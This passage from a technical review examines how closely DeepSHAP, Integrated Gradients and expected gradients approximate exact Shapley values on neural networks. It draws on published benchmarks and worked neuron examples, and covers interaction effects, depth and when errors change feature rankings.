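Chen, Lou and colleagues applied all the estimators to the HarsanyiNet itself, so the three errors in each row are for the same network and can be compared. DeepSHAP's error is 2.6 times FastSHAP's on Census, 2.8 times on Yeast and 1.4 times on TV News. The HarsanyiNet's tiny errors come from rounding, since its attributions are exact by construction.

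It is harder to judge whether an RMSE of 0.701 is large. The attributions explain the network's score for the correct class, and the paper reports neither the typical size of that score nor how the errors vary across inputs. An RMSE of 0.7 may be tolerable if the score typically changes by 20, but the attributions are useless if it changes by 1. The Yeast result also can't be compared with the Yeast result for ShapNets, because the networks and metrics differ.

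Part of the measured gap may come from a difference in baselines. The HarsanyiNet uses a baseline of zero, but Chen, Lou and colleagues do not state which baselines they gave DeepSHAP. If they used a background set of training inputs, DeepSHAP was estimating different Shapley values from the ones it was compared with.

### What carries over to ordinary networks

The AND gates make a HarsanyiNet unusually hard for DeepSHAP. Suppose a unit computes $3a - b$ and passes the result on only if both features are present. At the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), its output is 2, and either feature alone gives 0, so the exact Shapley values are 1 and 1. The Rescale rule handles nonlinearities with a single input and doesn't specify how to divide credit between a signal and the gate that multiplies it. If the software treats the open gate as a constant, DeepSHAP returns the weighted inputs, 3 and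 −1, an error of 2 on each feature.

An ordinary neuron with the same weights, $\mathrm{ReLU}(3a - b)$, also outputs 2 at this input. It outputs 3 with only $a$ present and 0 with only $b$, so the exact values are 2.5 and −0.5. DeepSHAP again returns 3 and −1, an error of 0.5 on each feature, which is a quarter of the error on the gated unit. The factor of four is specific to these weights, but the example shows why an error measured on a HarsanyiNet may not hold for a standard network, even one with the same accuracy on the same data.

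Both groups also had a reason to present DeepSHAP unfavourably, or at least no reason to look for its best settings. Their own methods had a built-in advantage, since Shallow ShapNets and HarsanyiNets are proven to give exact attributions for their own outputs. Neither architecture can explain any other network, so neither can replace DeepSHAP for someone who already has a trained network.

Both groups could have compared DeepSHAP with exact values on ordinary networks with little extra work. Wang and colleagues trained standard networks with residual connections on the same datasets, and they timed DeepSHAP on ordinary networks. On Yeast, computing the exact values for one input and one baseline would have taken 256 evaluations. Chen, Lou and colleagues computed $I(S)$ for every coalition on the tabular datasets, using ordinary five-layer networks, to show that such networks rely on only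 a few coalitions. The exact Shapley values follow from those numbers by simple addition, but the paper does not compare them with DeepSHAP.

DeepSHAP can also be inexact on ordinary ReLU networks, as the one-neuron example shows. This contradicts *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which describes DeepSHAP as exact for any composition of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline. The two studies do not establish how large the error typically is on trained networks without special modules or gates.

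### Recent tests on standard networks

Few researchers have directly measured how far DeepSHAP is from exact Shapley values, even in 2025 and 2026. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) is an exception. It compares DeepSHAP with full enumeration on a 12-input network that decodes errors in a quantum computer.

Most recent benchmarks test sampling methods, in ways that don't answer this question. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses boosted trees in its tabular tests, with exact values from TreeSHAP. It also enumerates exact values for two neural networks, but one classifies images, with 16 patches as features, and the other classifies text, with 14 words or word pieces. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) includes standard neural networks on four tabular datasets, among them bike rentals and German credit applications. However, it evaluates explanations of single predictions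 by their correlation with KernelSHAP's estimates, and even a high correlation with another estimator doesn't establish accuracy.

Boetius and colleagues argue that researchers test estimators on toy-sized networks or other models whose exact values are easy to compute, and that the results may not hold for realistic networks. Their own method, Verified SHAP, makes better tests possible. On the Mushroom dataset, it found exact Shapley values for the standard ReLU network, one with residual connections (199 seconds), and two with smooth activation functions (70 seconds for Swish and 670 seconds for tanh). Running DeepSHAP on the same four networks with the same background set would show how much its error depends on the architecture.

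## How do DeepLIFT and gradient methods compare on the same network?

On ordinary networks, both DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients can be far from the Shapley value. Ancona and colleagues compared them on three such networks in 2019, but in their text they report a difference between the two only on DNA data, where a mix of DeepLIFT rules did better. *OperatorSHAP* tested Integrated Gradients on eight physics problems, where its typical error ranged from 1% to 73% of the size of the reference attributions. Both studies used one fixed baseline per explanation, so neither measured expected gradients.

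### The 2019 study

Ancona and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel, occlusion, KernelSHAP, permutation sampling, and their own method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP). DASP treats the coalitions of a given size as a random distribution and passes its mean and variance through the network, once with a feature present and once with it absent. It estimates the feature's Shapley value as the difference between the two expected outputs, averaged over several coalition sizes.

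The comparison omits DeepSHAP because, with a single zero baseline, it matches DeepLIFT Rescale. The Rescale results therefore also apply to DeepSHAP on networks without the special modules and gates of ShapNet and HarsanyiNet, except possibly for the image network, which has max-pooling layers.

| Experiment | Network | Features | Inputs explained | Reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parkinson's | fully connected | 18 | 100 | exact, 262,144 evaluations per input |
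| DNA | two convolutional layers, average pooling, one dense layer | 200 | 50 | permutation sampling, about 800,000 iterations per input |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 784 | 50 | permutation sampling, 6 million evaluations |

The Parkinson's network predicts a severity score between 0 and 176 from a person's age, sex and 16 voice measurements. The DNA network looks for short patterns such as GATAA in sequences of 200 letters. LeNet-5 is an early convolutional network for recognising handwritten digits.

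Only the Parkinson's reference is exact, but the sampled ones are probably good enough. If each iteration on the DNA data was one network evaluation, 800,000 iterations make about 4,000 passes over the 200 positions. The standard error is then about $\sigma/63$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a position's marginal contribution. For MNIST, Ancona and colleagues do not state whether the 6 million evaluations were for each image or for all 50. The standard error is about $\sigma/87$ if they were for each image and $\sigma/12$ if they were for all 50. A count per image seems more likely because it implies about 21,000 evaluations per second, close to the 15,000 of the DNA run, whereas a count for all 50 implies only about 420.

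The study plots RMSE and Spearman correlation against the number of network evaluations. Each DASP evaluation counts as two because DASP propagates both a mean and a variance.

### The order of the methods

On the Parkinson's data, DASP came closer to the exact Shapley values than Integrated Gradients, occlusion and both DeepLIFT rules, even when it used only a few coalition sizes. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP eventually became more accurate than DASP, but they needed many more evaluations.

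On the DNA data, a mix of the two DeepLIFT rules came closer to the Shapley values than any other backpropagation method. It also beat occlusion, and only DASP and the sampling methods did better.

On MNIST, DASP again did much better than Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion. The sampling methods needed far more evaluations to match it, and permutation sampling outperformed KernelSHAP.

Ancona and colleagues plot these results as curves without printing error values, and their text does not rank Integrated Gradients against the two DeepLIFT rules on the Parkinson's data or MNIST. Their conference slides group the gradient-based methods together as very fast but poor estimators of Shapley values. They had an interest in that conclusion, since they meant DASP to fill the gap between fast methods and accurate ones. Still, the Parkinson's comparison is fairer to DeepLIFT than the ones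 on HarsanyiNets, because its reference values are exact and all methods explained the same network.

The MNIST errors are hard to compare with the others because most of the 784 pixels are black. If the data code black as 0, those pixels match the baseline, and Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and DASP all correctly assign them zero attribution. These zeros lower every method's RMSE. They can also raise the rank correlation, because the methods agree on a large block of tied pixels.

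Ancona and colleagues suspect that KernelSHAP did badly on MNIST because it assumes linearity. But it ran without regularisation, so it converges to the Shapley values on nonlinear networks too. A simpler explanation is that its regression has 784 unknowns and becomes unstable when the number of sampled coalitions is not much larger than that. In the *OperatorSHAP* experiments, with 1,024 features and 2,048 evaluations, KernelSHAP's error on one problem was 28 times the size of the reference attributions.

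### Why a mix of DeepLIFT rules did best on DNA

The mix uses the Rescale rule in the two convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the dense layer. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed the DNA task as a benchmark and recommended this mix for it. Ancona and colleagues don't explain why the mix also came closest to the Shapley values, but the way the two rules work suggests a reason.

RevealCancel adds the inputs that raise a neuron's value as one block and those that lower it as another. This gives exact Shapley values when each block has one input. With many inputs per block, the raising and lowering inputs would usually be added in a mixed order, which RevealCancel doesn't account for.

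One example is the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 0.5)$ at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). Splitting a and b into ten inputs each, with each new input contributing a tenth as much as the original, gives a twenty-input version.

| Inputs | Exact total for the raising inputs | Rescale | RevealCancel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 raising, 1 lowering | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 raising, 10 lowering | 0.004 | 0 | 0.25 |

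The neuron turns on only when raising inputs outnumber lowering inputs by at least six. This rarely happens when inputs enter in a random order, so the exact value is almost zero and Rescale is nearly right. RevealCancel still gives 0.25, because it only covers the case where all ten raising inputs enter together.

A convolutional filter in the DNA network covers several neighbouring positions and slides along the sequence. At most places it finds no match and may stay off throughout. Rescale passes no credit back through a neuron whose output is the same at the input and the baseline, but RevealCancel may pass back positive and negative amounts. The dense layer receives one average per filter. If a few of these averages dominate and oppose each other, the layer resembles the case in the first row of the table, where RevealCancel is better.

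This is a conjecture, and it depends on how many inputs matter to each neuron. Since the mix was recommended for this dataset, its success here doesn't show that it would be best for another network.

### Integrated Gradients on physics networks

*OperatorSHAP* reports numerical errors for Integrated Gradients on neural operators, which are networks that predict how a physical system behaves, such as how heat spreads. The features are the cells of a grid, and the output is the predicted value at one location. For most problems the baseline is zero everywhere.

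For grids too large to enumerate, the reference values come from the regression-adjusted estimator of Witter and colleagues with 300,000 evaluations. The metric is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the reference vector, so a method that returned only zeros would score 1. The table gives medians for eight of the twelve problems, all with 64 cells. Integrated Gradients used 50 steps and KernelSHAP used 1,024 evaluations.

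| Problem | Integrated Gradients, error | Integrated Gradients, Pearson correlation | KernelSHAP, error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat, two dimensions | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.009 |
| Heat, one dimension | 0.017 | 1.000 | 0.006 |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.038 | 1.000 | 0.014 |
| Burgers | 0.043 | 0.999 | 0.049 |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.101 | 0.994 | 0.026 |
| Darcy flow | 0.155 | 0.993 | 0.041 |
| Flow past a cylinder | 0.415 | 0.916 | 0.130 |
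| Shallow water | 0.731 | 0.729 | 0.258 |

Integrated Gradients is accurate enough for almost any use on the first four problems, but it is poor on shallow water. Errors in the reference can't explain the poor result, because KernelSHAP came much closer to the same reference and the paper's learned explainer came closer still (0.093). More steps would not help either, because on shallow water Integrated Gradients predicted the outputs of random coalitions less accurately than the learned explainer no matter how many steps it used.

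The paper attributes the good results to most of these networks being close to additive on masked inputs. The physics doesn't guarantee that a network will have this property. The advection equation, which moves a pattern sideways, is linear, so Integrated Gradients would be exact on a network that had learned it perfectly. But with 32 cells, the error for Integrated Gradients was 0.308, compared with 0.095 for KernelSHAP. Even KernelSHAP's attributions explained only 91% of the variation in the coalition outputs, so the trained network can't be additive on these masked inputs. A likely reason is that setting some cells to zero produces jagged inputs unlike the training data.

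The measured errors also rise on finer grids. For heat in two dimensions, the error of Integrated Gradients rises from 0.010 at 64 cells to 0.117 at 256 and 0.394 at 1,024. This is surprising, since Shapley values should approach Integrated Gradients as the grid gets finer. However, KernelSHAP's error at 256 cells is also 0.117, and the learned explainer's error at 1,024 cells is 0.391. Such different methods are unlikely to be wrong by nearly the same amount, so most of the measured error is probably noise in the reference. The attributions from Integrated Gradients also predicted the coalition outputs almost perfectly at all three sizes. Their true error at 1,024 cells is therefore probably well below 0.394, though this reference is too noisy to show how far below.

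A second set of tests replaces the predicted value with a yes-or-no output that indicates whether the prediction is closer to the full-input prediction than to the baseline prediction. The gradient of such an output is zero almost everywhere, so Integrated Gradients returned only zeros and had an error of exactly 1. The learned explainer's error was 0.160 on the Burgers problem with 64 cells. For a thresholded decision, gradient methods are therefore better applied to the score before the threshold, although they then explain a different output.

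An earlier version of the paper reported wrong results for Integrated Gradients because of a bug in PyTorch. On Apple GPUs, some versions before 2.11 compute wrong gradients for an operation on complex numbers that Fourier layers use. Anyone explaining a network with Fourier layers on a Mac can avoid the bug by updating PyTorch or running the calculation on the CPU.

### Feature-removal scores on images

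For large image classifiers, most published comparisons measure something other than distance from Shapley values. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) includes both kinds of test, so it illustrates the difference.

Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP, their learned estimator, only with sampling methods on four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, and two of the four models were tree ensembles. They measured each method's distance from converged KernelSHAP values. They included Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP only in the image experiments, where they considered true Shapley values infeasible to compute.

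The image experiments test explanations of ResNet-50, a large convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The exclusion score measures prediction accuracy as the most important regions are removed, so lower is better. The inclusion score measures accuracy as those regions are added, starting from none, so higher is better.

| Method | CIFAR-10, exclusion | CIFAR-10, inclusion | Imagenette, exclusion | Imagenette, inclusion |
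| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Integrated Gradients scores better than DeepSHAP on exclusion and worse on inclusion, though on Imagenette the inclusion scores are almost equal. Neither result shows which method's attributions are closer to the Shapley values. DeepSHAP's scores are similar to KernelSHAP's, but two methods can get the same removal score with very different attributions. The predictions also came from a separate model that Jethani and colleagues had trained to classify images with missing regions, so the test doesn't use the outputs that define the original network's Shapley values with a zero baseline.

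*Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) repeats the comparison on CIFAR-10 with similar metrics and finds a different order. DeepSHAP scores better both when features are inserted (0.291 against 0.241) and when they are deleted (−0.140 against 0.033). DeepSHAP's deletion score has a spread of ±0.173, so the reversal may not mean much. FastSHAP scored 0.748 on insertion, far above both.

Exact Shapley values were infeasible to compute for these images, but sampling could have provided reference values for a few of them. KernelSHAP took about 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 image in the experiments of Jethani and colleagues. Using 100 times as many samples for 50 images would have taken roughly 38 hours on the same hardware.

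Comparing attributions with Shapley values would require care when the features are superpixels. Jethani and colleagues divided each image into a 14-by-14 grid and added up the gradient attributions of the pixels in each square. For Integrated Gradients, this sum equals the attribution of the square as a single feature, but the Shapley values of the pixels don't generally add up to the Shapley value of the square. Suppose the output is $abc$, where a, b and c are pixels that each go from 0 to 1, and b and c belong to the same square. Integrated Gradients gives each pixel 1/3, which is its exact Shapley value. The sum for the square is 2/3, but the Shapley value of the square as a single feature is 1/2. A study that compares squares could therefore find an error of 1/6 for Integrated Gradients, even though it gives the exact Shapley value for every pixel.

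In their work on HarsanyiNet, Chen and colleagues avoided the size problem by computing exact Shapley values for only 12 features, chosen at random from the foreground of each image, and leaving the rest at their actual values. This takes only 4,096 evaluations per image, but the values are for a smaller game in which the other features are always present. They used this method to check networks that compute their own attributions, including the Deep ShapNet, whose attributions had an RMSE of 0.891 on MNIST and 0.409 on CIFAR-10. The same check would work for DeepSHAP or Integrated Gradients on any image classifier if the baseline differed from the image in only those 12 features.

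### Expected gradients

No one appears to have published a measurement of how far expected gradients, averaged over a background set, are from exact or heavily sampled Shapley values on a trained neural network. This applies to tabular data, images, text and transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

The recent *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes GradientSHAP as a sampling-based estimator of the expected Shapley value, a description that overlooks its bias. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) includes GradientSHAP in a benchmark of image models, with Gaussian noise added to the input. The benchmark scores explanations by localisation, or how well they pick out the object in the image. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, accurate attributions will fall on the water and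 score badly.

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, trained a separate network to predict Shapley values for vision transformers. They report more accurate explanations than those of methods such as attention rollout, GradCAM and LRP. None of these three estimates expected gradients, so the result doesn't show how accurate such estimates are.

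Text adds a difficulty because words are discrete. The survey by Chen and colleagues notes that Shapley values can handle discrete features but gradient methods cannot. Users get around this by taking gradients with respect to the vectors that represent the words. But the straight line between two of these vectors passes through points that correspond to no word, and the attributions depend on how the network behaves at those points.

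Measurements of Integrated Gradients can still limit the error of expected gradients if they cover the right baselines. Let $e(x')$ be the vector of errors of Integrated Gradients against baseline $x'$. The bias of expected gradients is the average of these vectors over the background set $D$ of $m$ baselines, and an average vector can't be longer than the average length:

$$\Bigl\| \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x' \in D} e(x') \Bigr\| \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x' \in D} \| e(x') \|$$

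With enough draws, the RMSE of expected gradients is therefore at most the average RMSE of Integrated Gradients over the same baselines. Results for a zero baseline can't be used to estimate this upper bound, because an all-zero input may be quite unlike the inputs in a background set. The bound applies only to absolute error. If the Shapley values have opposite signs for different baselines, averaging can shrink them too, and the relative error may then grow.

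A direct test would not need much compute. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* already computes exact values for small image and text classifiers, and the method of Boetius and colleagues can compute them for small tabular networks. With 100 baselines, enumerating all subsets of 16 features takes about 6.6 million evaluations per input.

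## Does the error grow with feature interactions?

DeepSHAP and expected gradients can both be wrong when features interact, but a stronger interaction doesn't always increase the error. In small examples, the error also depends on whether the interacting features have unequal weights or exponents. No published experiment appears to measure the distance from exact Shapley values while varying the strength or order of interactions, or the depth of a network.

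### Measuring interaction strength

The Harsanyi formula behind HarsanyiNet divides the change in output into amounts $I(S)$, one for each coalition $S$ of features, and the Shapley value splits each amount equally among the features in $S$. When $S$ has two or more features, $I(S)$ is an interaction, and its order is the number of features. A simple measure of interaction strength is the share of $\sum |I(S)|$ that comes from interactions. The absolute values stop positive and negative amounts from cancelling.

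Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, treat the contribution of each feature and each interaction as a function of the input. With a baseline of zero, $a^2 + \sin b + ab^2$ has the single-feature parts $a^2$ and $\sin b$ and the interaction $ab^2$. They prove that, under mild conditions, every function has exactly one such decomposition for a given baseline.

### One neuron at five thresholds

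An example is the neuron $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(3a + b + c - t)$ at the input (1, 1, 1) with baseline (0, 0, 0). Raising the threshold $t$ makes the output depend more on several features being present together. The Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients assign 60% of the output to feature $a$ at every threshold, because its weight is 3 out of a total of 5. Each error in the table is the estimate minus the exact value.

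| t | Output | Single-feature amounts | Pair amounts | Amount for all three | Exact share of a | Error in a's share | Error in output units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.67 | −0.07 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | +0.27 | +0.27 |

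The error is largest, as a share of the output, at $t = 4$. The neuron then turns on only if all three features are present, so the Shapley value gives each a third of the output. The two estimators still divide it 3:1:1.

The sign changes because a's larger weight increases its share only while a can turn the neuron on alone. At $t = 1$ and $t = 2$, a can turn it on alone but b and c can't. Feature a then gets its own amount plus half of each pair amount that includes it, for a total of more than 60%. From $t = 3$ upwards, a has no effect alone and gets at most half of any amount.

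The error passes through zero at $t = 2.5$. The output is then 2.5, of which 0.5 belongs to a alone, 1 to the pair a and b, and 1 to the pair a and c. Feature a gets 1.5, which is exactly 60% of the output. Both estimators are therefore correct even though 80% of the output comes from interactions.

The error doesn't grow steadily in output units. It is 0.27 at both $t = 1$ and $t = 4$, but the output is four times smaller at $t = 4$, so the relative error is four times larger. A study that reports only RMSE could miss this trend.

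*On the interpretability of neural network decoders* describes DeepSHAP's attributions as exact Shapley values of an approximated model, which is linear and built for each input. At $t = 4$, that model is $0.6a + 0.2b + 0.2c$. It matches the neuron at the baseline and at the input, but when only $a$ is present, it gives 0.6 and the neuron gives 0. A linear model has no interactions, so it splits the joint effect into three separate effects.

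Unequal weights are essential here. With equal weights, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2)$, the output also needs all three features, but both estimators correctly give each a third. More generally, if the output needs all $n$ features, the error in feature $i$'s share is

$$\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} - \frac{1}{n}$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weighted change. Suppose one feature has a weight of 3 and the others have weights of 1. The error on the first feature is then 0.25 with two features, 0.27 with three and 0.15 with ten, so a higher-order interaction can produce a smaller error.

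### Exponents in smooth functions

For smooth functions, there is an exact formula for the error of Integrated Gradients. It comes from the Taylor series, which writes a function as a sum of terms such as $a$, $ab$ and $a^2b$, with each feature measured from its baseline. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, prove that $I(S)$ equals the sum of the terms that contain exactly the features in $S$. The Shapley value divides each term equally among its features, while Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to their exponents. Subtracting one from the other gives

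$$e_i = \sum_{\kappa:\, \kappa_i > 0} \left( \frac{\kappa_i}{\sum_j \kappa_j} - \frac{1}{|S_\kappa|} \right) I(\kappa)$$

where $\kappa$ lists the exponents in a term, $S_\kappa$ is the set of features in it, and $I(\kappa)$ is its value at the input. Expected gradients average this error over the baselines.

A term contributes no error if its exponents are equal, which fits the agreement on functions that are linear in each feature. With unequal exponents, the error can shrink as more features interact. Among terms with a total exponent of 4, the error on feature a is 1/4 of the term for $a^3b$, 1/6 for $a^2bc$ and 0 for $abcd$.

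Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, like Belahcen and Mussard, object to the Shapley value's equal split. Their example is the function $a^{100}b$, for which Integrated Gradients attributes 100/101 of the output to feature $a$.

An interaction can also cause an error when $I(S)$ is zero, so a low measured interaction strength does not guarantee a small error. With input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the function $ab^2 - a^2b$ is 0 for every coalition, so all its Harsanyi amounts and Shapley values are 0. Integrated Gradients gives −1/3 to a and 1/3 to b, because the two terms cancel in the output but have different exponents.

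Terms with a total exponent of 1 or 2 never contribute to the error because they contain either one feature or two with equal exponents. The lowest-order terms that contribute are those like $a^2b$, which shrink with the cube of the distance between baseline and input. For a smooth network and a nearby baseline, halving the distance should reduce the relative error to about a quarter.

An experiment by Deng and colleagues fits this, although they designed it to check their formulas. They trained a three-layer network with smooth sigmoid activations on MNIST and predicted the attributions from Taylor terms up to the second order. The actual attributions differed from the predictions by 0.82% on average for Integrated Gradients and 1.18% for the Shapley value. The two predictions are the same up to that order, so if both tests used the same inputs and baselines, the two methods' attributions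 differed by at most about 2% on average. But Deng and colleagues made each baseline by adding random noise to the input, so the baselines may have been close to the inputs. The two methods could differ much more with a black image or a random training image as the baseline.

The formula doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks, which have no Taylor series at a threshold. Both papers suggest replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation. This approximation can explain how ReLU networks behave, but it doesn't measure their errors.

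Deng and colleagues also list the same formula for DeepSHAP as for the Shapley value. That result covers only one layer and assumes exact Shapley values within it, so it doesn't prove that DeepSHAP is exact. Deng and colleagues left the layer-by-layer methods out of their experiment for this reason. Multiplying exact values across layers can still give a wrong total, as the two-layer example showed.

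### Depth and multiplication

Depth is difficult to separate from interaction because adding layers usually changes the function. The threshold example can be built as a deeper network whose first layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(3a + b + c)$ and whose further layers each subtract 1 and apply another ReLU. After four further layers, DeepSHAP's relative error has risen from 0 to 0.27, but only because the function changed. The single neuron with $t = 4$ computes the same function and has the same DeepSHAP attributions, so its error is also 0.27.

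When a network multiplies signals together, depth can increase the error even if the interaction strength stays constant. Lundberg and Lee designed Deep SHAP's fast rule for a set of components that doesn't include multiplication of two signals. Gated units multiply a signal by a gate, and attention layers multiply vectors by weights that also depend on the input.

A natural extension uses the exact Shapley value for each product. For $y = uv$, the multiplier for $u$ is the average of $v$ at the baseline and at the input. This is exact for one product of two independent features. A deeper network can compute $ab^k$ by starting with $a$ and multiplying by $b$ in each of $k$ layers. Again at $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, the only nonzero Harsanyi amount is $I(\{a,b\}) = 1$ for every $k$.

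| Layers | Function | Exact value of a | Integrated Gradients | Layer-by-layer product rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $ab$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | $ab^2$ | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 3 | $ab^3$ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The product rule halves a's credit in every layer. Part of the error comes from the function's growing exponent and also occurs with Integrated Gradients. The rest is composition error. The software may treat products differently, so these numbers are not predictions for DeepSHAP on a particular transformer.

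The HarsanyiNet comparison comes closest to measuring the error on multiplicative layers. To make training easier, Chen and colleagues replaced each strict AND gate with a smooth one, which multiplies the signal by a root of a product of tanh values. Each unit started with ten inputs from the previous layer, and units in later blocks inherit the features of their inputs, so these networks can easily represent high-order interactions. But the researchers did not vary the interaction order, the depth or the gates, so we can't tell from their results which of these caused DeepSHAP's large errors.

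### Data, learned function or depth?

The claim that error grows with interactions could refer to the data, to the function that the network learned, or to the network's depth.

Existing results give little support to the idea that the error grows with feature interactions in the data. In the ShapNet study, DeepSHAP had its largest errors on the near-additive synthetic target, and in the *OperatorSHAP* test, Integrated Gradients was inaccurate on the linear advection equation. These results show that a nearly additive problem doesn't guarantee accurate attributions. However, neither study varied the interactions in the data while keeping the rest fixed, so they can't rule out an effect.

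The case that the learned function affects the error is stronger, though most of it comes from derivations. The threshold and exponent examples show how interactions cause errors. *OperatorSHAP* also reports that Integrated Gradients was accurate on networks close to additive, but those networks differed in many other ways. Boetius and colleagues warn that estimators, including DeepSHAP, can be inaccurate on highly nonlinear models or when interactions are strong, but they did not test DeepSHAP.

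Chen and colleagues found few strong interactions in ordinary tabular networks, and two image networks, ResNet-32 and VGG-16, also had few. Even a few strong interactions could still cause a large error if they involve features with unequal weights, and a count of strong interactions doesn't show their order, meaning how many features each one involves.

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of depth alone. The closest comparison is between Deep and Shallow ShapNets, where DeepSHAP's mean error was higher on the shallow version for two of the three datasets. But the two designs differ in more than depth, and the problems with that study's metric make small differences hard to interpret. Depth adds no error in at least one case, since DeepSHAP is exact for a sum of separate single-feature subnetworks of any depth.

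### An experiment to separate them

An experiment could use 12 features and 100 baselines, which would take 409,600 network evaluations per input. These outputs are enough to compute both the exact Shapley values and every $I(S)$. Interaction strength should be calculated for each baseline and then averaged, because positive and negative interactions from different baselines could otherwise cancel.

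Each target would combine single-feature effects with one product of two or four features. The product would have equal exponents, as in $ab$, or unequal ones, as in $a^3b$, at one of four strengths. Training networks of four depths from ten random starts on each target would give 640 networks. Testing 50 inputs per network would require about 13 billion evaluations. The 16-feature enumeration by Boetius and colleagues ran at about 1.6 million evaluations per second. At that speed, the evaluations would take a little over two hours, although deeper networks would be slower.

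To test whether the error depends more on interactions in the data or in the learned function, one could train some networks on an additive target with too few examples, so that they learn interactions the target lacks. One could train others on an interacting target with a penalty that keeps them nearly additive. If the error grows with the networks' measured interactions in both groups, the learned function matters more than the data.

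To isolate the effect of depth, one could train networks of several depths to copy the outputs and gradients of a single teacher network, both on the coalition inputs and on the straight lines from the baselines to the explained input. Exact Shapley values should then be nearly the same across the networks, and so should expected gradients. If DeepSHAP's error still rises with depth, a change in the function can't explain it. Repeating the test with gated layers would show whether multiplication makes the error rise faster with depth.

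When there are too many features to compute interactions exactly, they must be estimated. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) present ProxySHAP in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* and report that it is more accurate than earlier estimators and works with thousands of features. The choice of interaction index also affects which interactions are visible. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain that the Shapley–Taylor index divides interactions above its maximum order among smaller groups. With a maximum order of two, it would divide the three-way interaction at $t = 4$ equally among the three pairs. The neurons at $t = 3$ and $t = 4$ would then both appear to have only pairwise interactions, although the relative error is almost three times as large at $t = 4$.

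## Does a small error leave the conclusions about importance unchanged?

A small error can change which feature looks most important if two features have similar attributions. Adding a separate effect of b to the one-neuron example is enough to show this:

$$f(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - 1) + 0.8b$$

The output is 2.8 at the input (1, 1). It is 1 with only a present, 0.8 with only b present, and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

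| Method | a | b | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.3 | a |
| DeepSHAP | 1.33 | 1.47 | b |
| Expected gradients, many draws | 1.33 | 1.47 | b |

Each error is 0.17, or 6% of the change in output, but both fast methods rank the wrong feature first. The added term 0.8b causes no error itself, because it depends on only one feature. It brings the two attributions close enough for the neuron's error to reverse their order.

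### When two features keep their order

Suppose an estimator ranks feature $i$ above feature $j$. With $e_i = \hat\phi_i - \phi_i$ for the error on feature $i$, the exact gap is

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = (\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j) - (e_i - e_j) \;\ge\; (\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j) - |e_i| - |e_j|$$

If the estimated gap exceeds the sum of the two absolute errors, the right-hand side is positive and the order is correct. In the example, the estimated gap is 0.13 and the absolute errors sum to 0.33, so the order is not guaranteed to be correct. The same condition works for rankings by absolute value, because $|\hat\phi_i|$ differs from $|\phi_i|$ by at most $|e_i|$.

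The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If both errors are +0.2, the gap between the two features doesn't change, so their order stays the same however close they are.

Most studies report RMSE, which gives a much weaker guarantee. Two of the $n$ features could account for all of the squared error, and in the worst case their absolute errors sum to $\sqrt{2n}$ times the RMSE. To guarantee the order of two features, the estimated gap between them must therefore exceed about 5 times the RMSE with 12 features, and about 40 times with 784 pixels. Completeness doesn't tighten this bound, because the two worst-case errors are equal and opposite and so already sum to zero. Pölsterl and colleagues also found, when they compared sampling with SVEHNN, that a lower squared error doesn't necessarily mean a better ranking.

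Guaranteed bounds on two features' Shapley values establish their order without any estimate once the intervals stop overlapping. On the steel-plates and breast-cancer networks, where computing exact values was infeasible, Boetius and colleagues narrowed the bounds to within 1% of the network's output on either side of the midpoint in a median of 322 seconds. Bounds that narrow establish the order of any two features whose midpoints differ by more than 2% of the output.

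Significance tests address a different problem, which is how many samples a reliable ranking needs. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) presents procedures that keep sampling until the top $K$ features are correct with a chosen probability. One of them, StableSHAP, uses permutation sampling and concentrates its evaluations where the ranking is still ambiguous. In one case, it stopped at the initial 100 samples for marital status because that feature led by a wide margin.

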